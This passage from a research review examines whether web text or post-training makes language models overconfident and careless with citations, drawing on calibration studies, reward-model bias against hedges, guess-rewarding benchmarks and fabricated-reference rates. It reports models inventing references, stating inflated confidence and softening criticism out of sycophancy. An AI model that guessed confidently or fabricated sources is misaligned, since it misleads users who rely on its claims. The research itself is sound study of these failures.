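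Their method, known as EK-FAC, also accounts for how the loss curves as parameters change, which TracVC's simpler gradient comparison leaves out. To check whether this matters, they fine-tuned the small model GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, then repeated the fine-tuning without the 300 documents that each method rated most influential. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well, was 22.15 after random removal, 22.45 after removal guided by TracIn (the method TracVC adapts), and 23.05 after removal guided by EK-FAC. TracIn therefore found influential documents, but removing them raised perplexity above the random-removal level by only a third as much as removing those EK-FAC found.

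### Markers of certainty in training text

Before anyone traced individual documents, researchers counted words of certainty and doubt. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) gave GPT-3 trivia questions and started its answers with one of 50 phrases, such as "I'm certain it's" or "I think it's". Across four question sets, the model was right 47% of the time after expressions of doubt and 40% after expressions of certainty.

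Verbs that take the truth of a statement for granted lowered accuracy the most. On questions about capital cities, "We realize it's" led to 14% accuracy, while many other phrases led to 100%. Phrases that cite a source, such as "Wikipedia says it's", improved accuracy in three of the four question sets, even though nobody had checked the source. GPT-4 showed the same patterns with smaller differences.

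The researchers looked for an explanation in the Pile, a public training corpus. In its text from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, "I'm sure" and "It must be" appeared 280 times per million words in questions and 104 in answers. "It could be" and "Maybe it's" appeared 222 times per million words in questions and 436 in answers. People asking for help often write things like "I'm sure it's a simple error", while people who know the answer often soften it out of politeness. A model that imitates this text could learn to associate expressions of doubt with good answers.

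Percentages had a similar problem. Accuracy usually peaked when the inserted phrase expressed 70% to 90% certainty and dropped at 100%. In a sample of 100 uses of "100%" in the Pile, 44 were negated, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty.

These counts offer a plausible but unproven explanation, since Zhou and colleagues did not change the training text and retrain a model. Their results do show that a word's dictionary meaning is a poor guide to what a model learns from it.

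In later work covering more kinds of text, *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) counted markers in news articles, research papers, Reddit comments and books. Their use varied widely. For example, "100" as a percentage was especially common in news, and "50" in books and Reddit comments. In three of four instruction-tuning datasets, words that strengthen a claim outnumbered words that weaken it. The exception was Tülu 3, and the OLMo 2 developers used a version of that dataset for post-training.

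Ulmer and colleagues also found that markers common in these texts tended to be common in the answers of six commercial models, with rank correlations of 0.33 to 0.53, where 1 would mean an identical order. They acknowledge that they do not know whether the models trained on these texts. The markers also include ordinary words such as "will", "must" and "could", so almost any two collections of English text might show some correlation.

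Counting markers such as "certainly" and "undoubtedly" also misses much of the unsupported text on the web. The sentence "It lowers your blood sugar" is fully assertive, but it contains no word of certainty or doubt.

### Retraining without a class of pages

Nobody appears to have retrained a model without a particular class of pages and measured its confidence, which would settle the matter. Estimates of a single document's influence cannot replace that experiment. If a thousand listicles repeat the same health claim, removing any one changes almost nothing, even if removing all of them would change the model's answer. Ruis and colleagues note that removing many documents together can have effects that their estimates do not capture.

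Researchers could train one model on an ordinary corpus and another on the same corpus with, say, all listicles replaced by well-sourced pages on the same topics. A third model, trained with randomly chosen pages replaced by the same kind of well-sourced text, would show how much of any difference comes from adding that text rather than from removing listicles. All three would need the same number of training tokens, the same post-training, and several runs each to measure chance variation.

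Testing the effect of removing a whole class of pages takes a handful of training runs, rather than one for every document. Wettig and colleagues' experiment on the mix of page formats came close to such a test, but it measured only accuracy. Models as small as theirs may not state their confidence reliably when asked. Researchers could still score how assertively the models write and check how well their token probabilities match their accuracy.

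## Measured confidence before and after post-training

Nobody has retrained a model without listicles to measure their effect on confidence, but many developers publish both a base model and the assistant they made from it. The two share their pretraining, so any difference in confidence between them must come from post-training. If an assistant is overconfident where its base model was not, unsupported web text is unlikely to be the direct cause. Researchers have often compared the two on token probabilities, less often on stated confidence, and seldom on how confident their wording sounds.

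### Token probabilities

On multiple-choice questions, a base model's token probabilities usually match its accuracy fairly well. But *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) reports a quick test in which models trained with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) appeared very miscalibrated. In RLHF, people choose the better of two answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the assistant learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

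Much of the damage was easy to undo. The researchers changed the *temperature* $T$, which flattens a set of probabilities when it is above 1:

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model gives one answer 95% and splits the rest evenly between three others. Setting the temperature to $T = 2.5$ lowers the 95% to 63% and keeps the answers in the same order. This one temperature largely fixed calibration on several different tests. RLHF had therefore exaggerated the models' confidence without erasing the information behind it. Kadavath and colleagues warn, however, that more intensive reinforcement learning might do damage that adjusting the temperature cannot fix.

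OpenAI reported in 2023 that RLHF had worsened GPT-4's calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) then reproduced the finding on the base and chat versions of Llama-2-70B.

Another possible cause is the *chat template*, the markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. Researchers normally test assistants with the template and base models without it. To separate the template's effect from that of post-training, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six base models and the matching assistants on MMLU, running the assistants both with and without the template. It measured confidence in all four options of each question, not only in the one the model chose. The table gives the expected calibration error, averaged over the six pairs.

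| Measure of confidence | Base model | Assistant, no template | Assistant with template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability of each option | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" for a proposed answer | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated on a scale from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

When confidence is measured by the token probability of each option, post-training accounts for about five-sixths of the increase in calibration error, and the template accounts for the rest. Average accuracy rose slightly at both steps, so a loss of knowledge does not explain the assistants' worse calibration.

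In *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026) compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on three question sets. Calibration error based on answer probabilities was higher after instruction tuning for all nine pairs of model and question set.

*Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) found the same effect in two coding models. After instruction tuning, they were more certain of programs that failed their tests. In one comparison, tuning nevertheless improved discrimination, raising AUROC from 0.44 to 0.57. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

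### Calibration over meanings

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) measured a model's confidence in free-text answers by sampling 50 answers to each question, grouping those with the same meaning, and taking the largest group's share. If 35 of the 50 answers name Paris, the confidence is 70%. The paper reports more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Base models that answered in a few words or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated by this measure, and small ones did as well as large ones.

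Nakkiran and colleagues start their explanation from the training loss. Suppose a base model gives its main answer 70% of the probability on a set of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the probability to 60% would reduce the average loss on those questions by about 0.02. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. They then argue, less rigorously, that pretraining makes such easy improvements whenever the model can predict the distribution of its answers before answering.

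This condition helps predict when calibration will fail. A base model that reasons step by step through a mathematics problem can't predict its final answer before it starts, and such models were underconfident in these tests. On school mathematics, the most common answer was almost always right, but many samples gave a different one.

Calibration can also fail when training stops minimising prediction loss. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The version trained on example answers by ordinary next-token prediction stayed fairly well calibrated, but the one also trained on pairs of better and worse answers was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training harms calibration more than training on examples does. However, the comparison covers only one family of models, and the researchers cite earlier work that attributed miscalibration to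 instruction tuning and synthetic data.

These base models were presumably trained on many listicles and product pages, yet their confidence still matched their accuracy. The usual share of unsupported text in a corpus therefore does not make a base model overconfident in general. However, the four question sets covered only mathematics and general factual questions. Theory predicts overconfidence on questions where most pages copy the same error, and a good average score could hide it.

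### Stated confidence

The difference between base models and assistants is harder to interpret when researchers ask the models for a percentage. Proskurina and colleagues had each model choose an answer, then asked it for the probability that the answer was correct. The table gives averages over their three question sets, in percent.

| Model | Base: accuracy | Base: stated confidence | Tuned: accuracy | Tuned: stated confidence |
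|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79 | 46 | 79 | 56 |
| Mistral-7B | 66 | 70 | 71 | 93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72 | 48 | 76 | 91 |

The tuned Mistral and Llama models stated an average confidence of 90% to 94% on every question set, although their accuracy ranged from 60% to 83%. The base models' average confidence was below their accuracy in eight of the nine cases. If assertive web text taught models to state high percentages, the base models should already have done so.

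Tuning raised stated confidence in all nine cases. Most of the base models were underconfident, so the increase reduced calibration error in six cases. This result may help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed about whether instruction tuning improves the calibration of stated confidence.

A base model's percentages also depend heavily on how the researcher asks. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, asked the same Qwen2.5-7B base model to reason about a set of paragraphs, answer a question and state its confidence. It was right 39.7% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.53. If it was overconfident throughout, its stated confidence must have averaged about 93%, compared with 27% to 60% in the tests by Proskurina and colleagues.

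Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found large errors in the base models' percentages partly because they asked about all four options for each question, three of which were wrong. A model that answers "50%" to everything is then much too confident. If a researcher asks only about the answers the model chose, and most of those are right, the same model is underconfident. This makes it hard to treat a base model's stated confidence as something it learned from the web.

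Post-training does not remove the information a model would need for better confidence estimates. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity in base models that is related to confidence. In all three model families tested, adding or subtracting this pattern changed the confidence stated by the assistants trained from those base models. In a related experiment, adjusting stated confidence to match a model's internal signal of accuracy cut calibration error from 35.1% to 3.3% in one model.

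Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also tested whether a model is more confident in an answer it has written than in the same answer from someone else. They put an answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. Across the six assistants, average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by 16 percentage points when measured as the probability of "true", 18 points as a stated percentage, and 27 points on the verbal scale.

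This matches the prediction, but post-training could have the same effect if it rewards assistants for standing by their answers. Repeating the test on base models, with two named speakers instead of chat turns, would help separate these explanations.

### Hedges and plain statements

Assertive wording is the most direct thing a model could learn from pages that give no evidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models from 2023 or earlier, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions. With an ordinary prompt, only 5% of the answers contained any expression of certainty or doubt. Nearly all were plain statements such as "The answer is (A)."

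The researchers then used 48 other prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning, a level of certainty, or both. Expressions of certainty now appeared in 20% of answers and hedges in 14%. The wording gave some indication of accuracy, since 68% of the hedged answers were wrong, but so were 47% of the answers that expressed certainty.

Readers also treat plain statements as confident. In a related experiment, 25 people saw a difficult question about a capital city and only the opening words of an AI's answer, then decided whether to rely on it. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as they relied on expressions of certainty. They relied on hedged answers about 10% of the time.

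Zhou and colleagues also compared models from different stages of training. When the prompt asked for a level of certainty, the base versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 and an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 all produced more hedges than expressions of certainty. Expressions of certainty were more common in the versions trained with RLHF.

To look for the cause, the researchers gave a public reward model questions about capital cities and answers with different openings. Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, expressions of certainty 0.82 and hedges −1.86. In the preference datasets used to train this reward model, hedges appeared in 4.47% of the preferred texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly rarer in the preferred texts, at 2.72% compared with 2.95%. The people choosing between texts therefore disfavoured hedges without favouring expressions of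 certainty.

The differences in the datasets are small. The preferred and rejected texts differed in more than their hedges, so some hedged answers may have been rejected because they were worse. The reward model's scores are clearer evidence of a bias, since the questions stayed the same while the wording changed. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues cite Leng and colleagues (2025), who similarly found that reward models often give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whether or not the answers are correct.

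Post-training is therefore the more likely source of phrases such as "I'm certain". There is less evidence about the source of plain statements such as "It lowers your blood sugar", which are much more typical of pages that give no evidence. Zhou and colleagues compared the training stages using prompts that asked for a level of certainty, so their results do not show whether a base model would answer an ordinary question as plainly as an assistant does.

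Counts of hedges in human writing don't settle this either. Ulmer and colleagues' counts varied so much between kinds of text that whether a chatbot looks cautious or bold can depend on which kind it is compared with. A fair comparison would have people and models answer the same questions, and would account for how much each knew.

### Summaries that claim too much

A statement can also be too strong because it leaves out a limit. "Evening walks lower blood sugar" has no word like "definitely" in it, but it applies a finding about people with diabetes to everyone.

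*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries from ten models with the original scientific texts. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most of the models made broader claims than the original texts even when prompted for accuracy. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

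Training on headlines and abstracts could plausibly teach a model to summarise this way. But the models the paper names, such as ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, have already been post-trained, so the effect of pretraining can't be isolated from their summaries. Post-training could encourage the same omissions if human raters prefer short, readable summaries. A base model can write summaries if its prompt includes a few examples. Giving a base model and the assistant built from it the same papers and the same careful examples would show whether the habit existed before post-training.

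### Grading that rewards guessing

Post-training can encourage overconfidence even when it doesn't use human preferences. Developers also train models on tasks with checkable answers and compare them on benchmarks. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists MMLU-Pro, GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the major tests that give no credit for "I don't know" and so reward guessing.

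A penalty for errors changes the best strategy. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $\lambda$ points, and "I don't know" earns zero. A model with probability $p$ of being right should answer only if

$$p - \lambda(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, and if the penalty is nine points, when it is more than 90% likely. Kalai and colleagues want to change how established benchmarks are scored instead of adding more hallucination tests, because those benchmarks dominate the leaderboards.

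### Rewards for calibrated confidence

Damani and colleagues changed the training reward itself. Their model gives an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. If $z$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = z - (q - z)^2$$

The squared term is the *Brier score*, which penalises the distance between the stated confidence and the outcome. For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

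$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The average reward is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that probability as its confidence. With an ordinary reward for correctness, a guess that has a 10% chance of being right receives 0.1 on average, whatever confidence the model states. With the new reward, the same guess receives an average of −0.63 if the model states 90% confidence and 0.01 if it states 10%.

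If the reward were the Brier term alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Adding the point for correctness removes this incentive. The point would not be enough if a logarithmic penalty replaced the Brier term, because an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn zero.

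The researchers trained the Qwen2.5-7B base model on 20,000 examples from HotpotQA, whose questions require information from two paragraphs. They had removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. They also tested the trained models on six other question sets.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on other sets | Calibration error |
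|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Trained for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Trained with the calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained for correctness was wrong 37% of the time on HotpotQA, with a calibration error of 0.37, and 46% of the time on the other sets, with a calibration error of 0.46. These matching figures suggest that it stated near-certainty in almost every answer. The calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and more than halved it elsewhere, with little effect on accuracy. Asking the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence helped much less, lowering its calibration error on HotpotQA only to 0.34.

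Both trained models started from the same base model, so they had learned from the same web text, and neither had gone through preference training. The difference in reward alone therefore made one nearly certain and the other well calibrated.

A calibration reward does not always help a model tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three off-the-shelf reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. When the researchers trained one of them, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward, its calibration error fell, but its AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, did not improve. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard mathematics set than on an easier one, but its average confidence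 was only 9.7% lower.

The reason is that reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model already tries. Suppose the model states a particular confidence value with probability $\pi$. If $u$ is the expected reward for that value and $J$ the average reward over all values, the training signal for it is

$$\pi\,(u - J)$$

If a model states 30% confidence only once in a thousand answers, it gets hardly any training on that value, even where 30% would be correct. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained the model on examples covering the whole range of confidence values. For a question that the model solved 30% of the time, the target was 65% for a correct answer and 15% for a wrong one, halfway between the success rate and the actual result. Adding this step improved calibration and discrimination with all five reinforcement learning methods they tested.

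The reasoning models had already gone through post-training, so their habit of stating high numbers need not come from web text.

### Error and abstention in current models

Leading models in late 2026 differ greatly in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* scores models on factual questions, subtracting errors from correct answers, and does not penalize refusals. Its "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partial answers and refusals.

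Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy on the test, 68%, and a net score of 46. This implies that it answers about 22% of the questions wrongly and gives a partial answer or none to the other 10%, for a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it gets about 59% of the questions right and fewer than 5% wrong. A benchmark that counted only correct answers would rank Fable 5.1 higher, even though Fable 5.1 makes more than four times as many errors.

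Both companies probably train on much of the same public web, so this gap more likely comes from differences in post-training than from differences in how much unsupported text the models were trained on. They do not publish enough about their training data to confirm this.

A model can easily achieve a low hallucination rate by refusing to answer. In an earlier set of results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%. The leading models have improved on both accuracy and hallucination rate. In an older set, the highest accuracy was 57% and the lowest hallucination rate was 17%, compared with 68% and 4% now. The comparison is approximate because the October 2026 version removed questions that had become too easy.

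Developers also report progress in their *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, that model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty. Reducing hallucination was also one of its main training objectives.

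Tests of stated confidence show less consistent progress. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions. Two had better Brier scores than the human tester, but several did worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating a suitably low confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and those using more reasoning effort generally did better, but newer models were not always better.

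Current models can also, to some extent, rank very difficult problems by how likely they are to solve them. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 open conjectures in geometry and analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a probability for each and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. Its probabilities predicted which conjectures it would settle with an AUROC of 0.714, even though it had excluded those it thought it was unlikely to settle.

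### Responsibility for overconfidence

The evidence suggests that post-training is the main cause of miscalibrated token probabilities. Base models are usually well calibrated, the assistants trained from them are less so, and the difference remains when researchers remove the chat template. Post-training is also the main suspected cause of miscalibration in stated confidence, but the percentages base models give vary too much with the prompt to be a reliable baseline.

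It is harder to tell how much of a model's assertive wording comes from pretraining and how much from post-training. Post-training can only reinforce a style that the model already produces, and web text contains a vast number of plain assertions for the model to learn from. A reward model that penalises hedges would then make such assertions more common in the assistant's answers. In that case, web text and post-training would both be causes, and an experiment that changed only one could miss the effect of the other.

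Comparisons with base models are also limited because recent base models learn from more than ordinary web pages. Olmo 3's quality filter favours text that resembles chat, and newer crawls contain text written by chatbots. A base model may therefore pick up some of an assistant's habits before its own post-training, and comparing the two would then understate how much of the assistant's style comes from post-training of any model.

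## Measured citation behaviour

People suspect that training on unsupported text makes models careless with sources as well as overconfident. A model can cite works from memory, cite pages that a search engine has found for it, or decide which of several conflicting sources to follow. Only citing from memory reflects pretraining directly. When the sources are in the prompt, the model's behaviour also depends heavily on post-training and, in a search-based assistant, on how the search engine ranks pages.

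### Why references are easy to imitate

Ordinary pretraining gives a model little practice in linking a claim to its source. A model trained on the magazine's report of the evening walks learns to predict the report's words. It doesn't have to predict which magazine printed them, and text extraction has usually removed the page's address. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) argue in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* that this is why models cite unreliably.

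Pages that cite other works give a language model some practice at predicting references, but less than one might expect. In a research paper, a claim may be followed only by a number such as 14, with the full reference many pages later. On an ordinary web page, the source is often a link, which text extraction may remove. A page with no references, such as "9 Proven Benefits of Walking After Dinner", provides no practice.

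The form of a reference is much easier to learn. It has surnames and initials, a year, a title in the vocabulary of the field and the name of a journal. A model can predict nearly all of this correctly and still produce a reference to nothing. Suppose a reference has 40 tokens and the model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the whole reference is right is only

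$$0.98^{40} \approx 0.45$$

The wrong 55% would look much like the rest, since most of them contain only one or two wrong tokens.

### Rates of fabricated references

In a 2023 test by Walters and Wilder on 42 topics, 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Every fabricated citation combined a real journal with an article title that did not exist.

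Recent models still cite papers that appear not to exist when they work without a search engine. For *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026), Topaz, Zhang and colleagues removed one reference from each of 69 passages in biomedical papers and asked models to supply it in full, with an identifier such as a DOI. They accepted any real paper, whether or not it supported the passage. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four indexes, and only 14.9% were correct in every detail. For the five models released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that could not be found, and 31.8% were correct in every detail.

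The share of responses with a fabricated reference ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the very small Ministral 3B. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to give a reference in 52.1% of its responses and fabricated 21.3% of the references it did give. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest share of fully correct responses, at 54.6%.

Even when a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it often got the authors wrong. The journal was correct in 97.1% of these references and the year in 95.8%, but the author list was correct in only 51.7%. Typically the first author was right and the coauthors were invented, possibly because papers usually cite a work by its first author and "et al.", so the coauthors' names appear much less often in the training text.

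Copying from bad text doesn't seem to be the main cause. In 50 of the 69 passages, the reference that Topaz and colleagues had removed was a fabrication from a published paper. The models rarely reproduced it. The titles they generated had an average similarity of 0.34 to the published fabrication, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the identifiers matched in 0.1% of cases. Some of those papers may have appeared too late to be in the models' training data, but the models evidently did not need an existing fabrication to copy.

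Measured fabrication rates also depend on how strictly researchers match references to databases. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) collected 69,557 citations from ten models and scored each from 0 to 100 for how well its title, authors and year matched a real work. When citations scoring below 80 counted as fabricated, the rate was 42% overall and ranged from 11.4% to 56.8% across models. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduced the overall rate to 17% and the range to 9.3% to 23.8%. A second model with web access judged 71 of 75 citations scoring between the two thresholds to be real, so the lower rates are probably more accurate.

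Measurement errors can be far larger than this. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 published surveys of research on language models were fabricated. A new audit of the reference lists in the papers' source files put the figure at about 0.14%. Published papers therefore seem to contain far fewer invented references than models produce, presumably because people write or check most reference lists. The detection company GPTZero still found more than 100 in papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, according to *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026).

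Naser's results suggest that models fabricate fewer references where they have seen more text about the works. The fabrication rate was 26.6% in language technology and AI, where most papers are free to read, and 50.1% in structural engineering, which publishes mainly in subscription journals. All ten models fabricated more often when asked for recent references than for classic ones, by 19 percentage points overall. This fits Kalai and Vempala's argument that there is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate about works that its training data mentions many times. Paywalls could therefore contribute to fabrication by keeping papers out of the training data, which is a different problem from text that gives no evidence. Abstracts may even reduce fabrication, since the journal's page puts the title and authors next to the finding.

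Models' answers also contain some usable information about which references are real. When a model gave the same reference in at least two of three attempts, the reference was real 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references it gave only once. Post-training could use this difference to teach a model when to decline to give a reference.

### Answers without any citation

Naser also gave all ten models the same topics without asking for references, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a formal citation, real or fabricated. The software counted a citation only if it found at least two features, such as an author with a year, a journal name or a DOI, so it would have missed an informal phrase such as "a Danish trial found".

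This is the citation behaviour that most resembles unsupported web text. A model that has read millions of pages of advice without references could well have learned to leave them out. But post-training could also produce the habit, if human raters dislike references in a conversation. Naser tested only post-trained assistants, and putting the same questions to base models would help separate the two explanations.

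Language models seem able to spot claims that need a source, even when they don't provide one. Wikipedia's editors mark such claims with the label "Citation needed". When *Aligning Large Language Model Behavior with Human Citation Preferences* (2026) compared people and models on which sentences require a citation, most models chose the labelled sentences more often than people did. Llama 70B and DeepSeek did so over 25% more often. The paper suggests that this tendency comes from the training data. If so, web text contains many unsupported claims but has also taught models something about which claims need evidence. The comparison can't confirm the cause, because it did not vary the models' training data.

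### The bias towards highly cited work

When models cite real papers from memory, they mostly cite famous ones. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 the opening pages of 166 machine-learning papers. They left in the citation numbers, removed the reference lists, and asked GPT-4 to suggest the missing references. The papers appeared after GPT-4's training data ended, so it could not have memorised their reference lists.

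About 64% of GPT-4's suggested references existed. Their median citation count was 1,326 higher than that of the works the human authors had cited. The difference remained when the researchers controlled for year, venue, title length and number of authors. When GPT-4 invented a reference, the work the human authors had cited there tended to have few citations. The invented references also resembled real ones in title length and year, which is further evidence that the model had learned the form of a reference.

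The preference also appears outside machine learning. In *How Deep Do Large Language Models Internalize Scientific Literature and Citation Practices?*, Algaba, Holst and colleagues (2025) found it in 274,951 references that GPT-4o generated for 10,000 papers across scientific fields, although the share of references that existed varied considerably by field.

The obvious explanation is frequency in the training text, since a work with thousands of citations appears in thousands of documents. This explanation doesn't depend on whether those documents give evidence, so a famous trial would have the same advantage even if every page that mentioned it described its methods in full.

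Memory may not be the only cause, however. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) compared the citations that models and human experts chose from identical sets of papers. Every model concentrated its citations on a small share of the papers, much more than random selection would, and never cited some others that appeared many times. The experts showed no comparable effect. The models may have recognised the better-known papers, or they may favour similar kinds of titles and abstracts.

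Researchers sometimes cite a paper to criticise it. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) found that models tone down such criticism when they write the citing sentence themselves, so readers lose a sign that the evidence is disputed. The paper mentions sycophancy, a general bias towards agreeableness, as a possible cause but leaves the question open. It did not test the influence of uncritical web pages.

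### Training a model to name its sources

If models cite badly because they get little practice, then more practice should help. *Galactica* (2022) describes an early science model that learned to predict references from the text around them, and its larger versions chose the right reference more often. Khalifa and colleagues went further and tried to make a model cite the training document from which it had learned a fact. Their method has four steps:

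1. They assembled 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four invented people, and gave every document an identifier made from surnames, such as "bro-goo-aus-joh".
2. They continued pretraining TinyLlama on the documents with the identifiers inserted.
3. They fine-tuned it on questions about half of the documents. Each example contained the answer and the identifier of the document that supported it.
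4. They tested it on questions about the other half, which it had seen only in pretraining.

The software allowed only identifiers that existed, so the model could cite the wrong document but could not invent one.

The model's ability to cite documents depended heavily on where the identifier appeared. When it appeared once, at the start or end of a document, the model mostly failed to cite documents from the second half. When it followed every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of those questions correctly and named the right document for 47.3% of its correct answers. It therefore got both right about 42% of the time. Repeating the identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. Placing the identifier once at the end also worked reasonably well if the model learned to recite the rest of the document before citing it.

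Success also required several versions of each document, each with its sentences in a different order. Repeating the same facts in other documents improved the answers but not the citations, so a model can learn a fact well without learning to link it to its source.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Cite Pretrain*, tried the idea on real text from Wikipedia, Common Crawl and research papers, and on fictional documents that no model had seen. They identified each document by its title. Many Common Crawl pages had no usable title, so a language model wrote one.

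The simpler method, *passive indexing*, adds the document's title to the end of each passage. *Active indexing* also trains the model on synthetic questions and answers. Some give the model a title and require it to recall facts from the document. Others require it to write an answer that combines several documents and to name the source of each statement.

The table gives Qwen-2.5-7B's citation precision, the percentage of its citations that were right. For Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a citation was right if the cited document supported the statement. For the other two, it had to match the document the question was based on. All versions of Qwen learned the citation format through fine-tuning, while GPT-4.1's prompt included three examples.

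| Documents | No extra pretraining | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0 | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Common Crawl | 5.9 | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Research papers | 0.6 | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| New fictional documents | 0.9 | 2.4 | 24.4 | not tested |

Wikipedia is the exception in the first column because its titles usually name what the articles describe, so a model can often guess them. GPT-4.1's zero for Common Crawl is not a fair measure of its memory, because another model had made up the titles and GPT-4.1 had no way to know them. Its result on research papers is more informative. Its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but it cited none of the right papers.

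Qwen's citations also improved much more than its answers. On research papers, citation precision rose from 2.4% with passive indexing to 32.6% with active indexing, while answer accuracy rose only from 65.7 to 66.6. Extra passes with passive indexing did not produce the same gain. In a test on the fictional documents, they made the model better at naming a document from its full text (from 27.0% to 74.6%) but worse at naming the source of its own answers (from 7.8% to 6.0%).

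These experiments show that models cite badly partly because they haven't practised linking facts to sources. They don't show that unsupported text also causes bad citation. The research papers in the corpus were full of evidence, but the model could hardly cite them until it was trained specifically to do so. Replacing every listicle in a corpus with well-sourced articles would give a model more references to imitate, but the model might still not learn where it had read a particular fact.

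### Which evidence persuades a model

A model given sources has to judge them but doesn't need to remember them. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages on disputed questions such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one passage arguing for "yes" and one for "no", without the pages' URLs, and asked for an answer. A passage's *win rate* is the share of its pairings in which the model gave that passage's answer. They tested GPT-4, an early Claude and three open models, all of which are now old.

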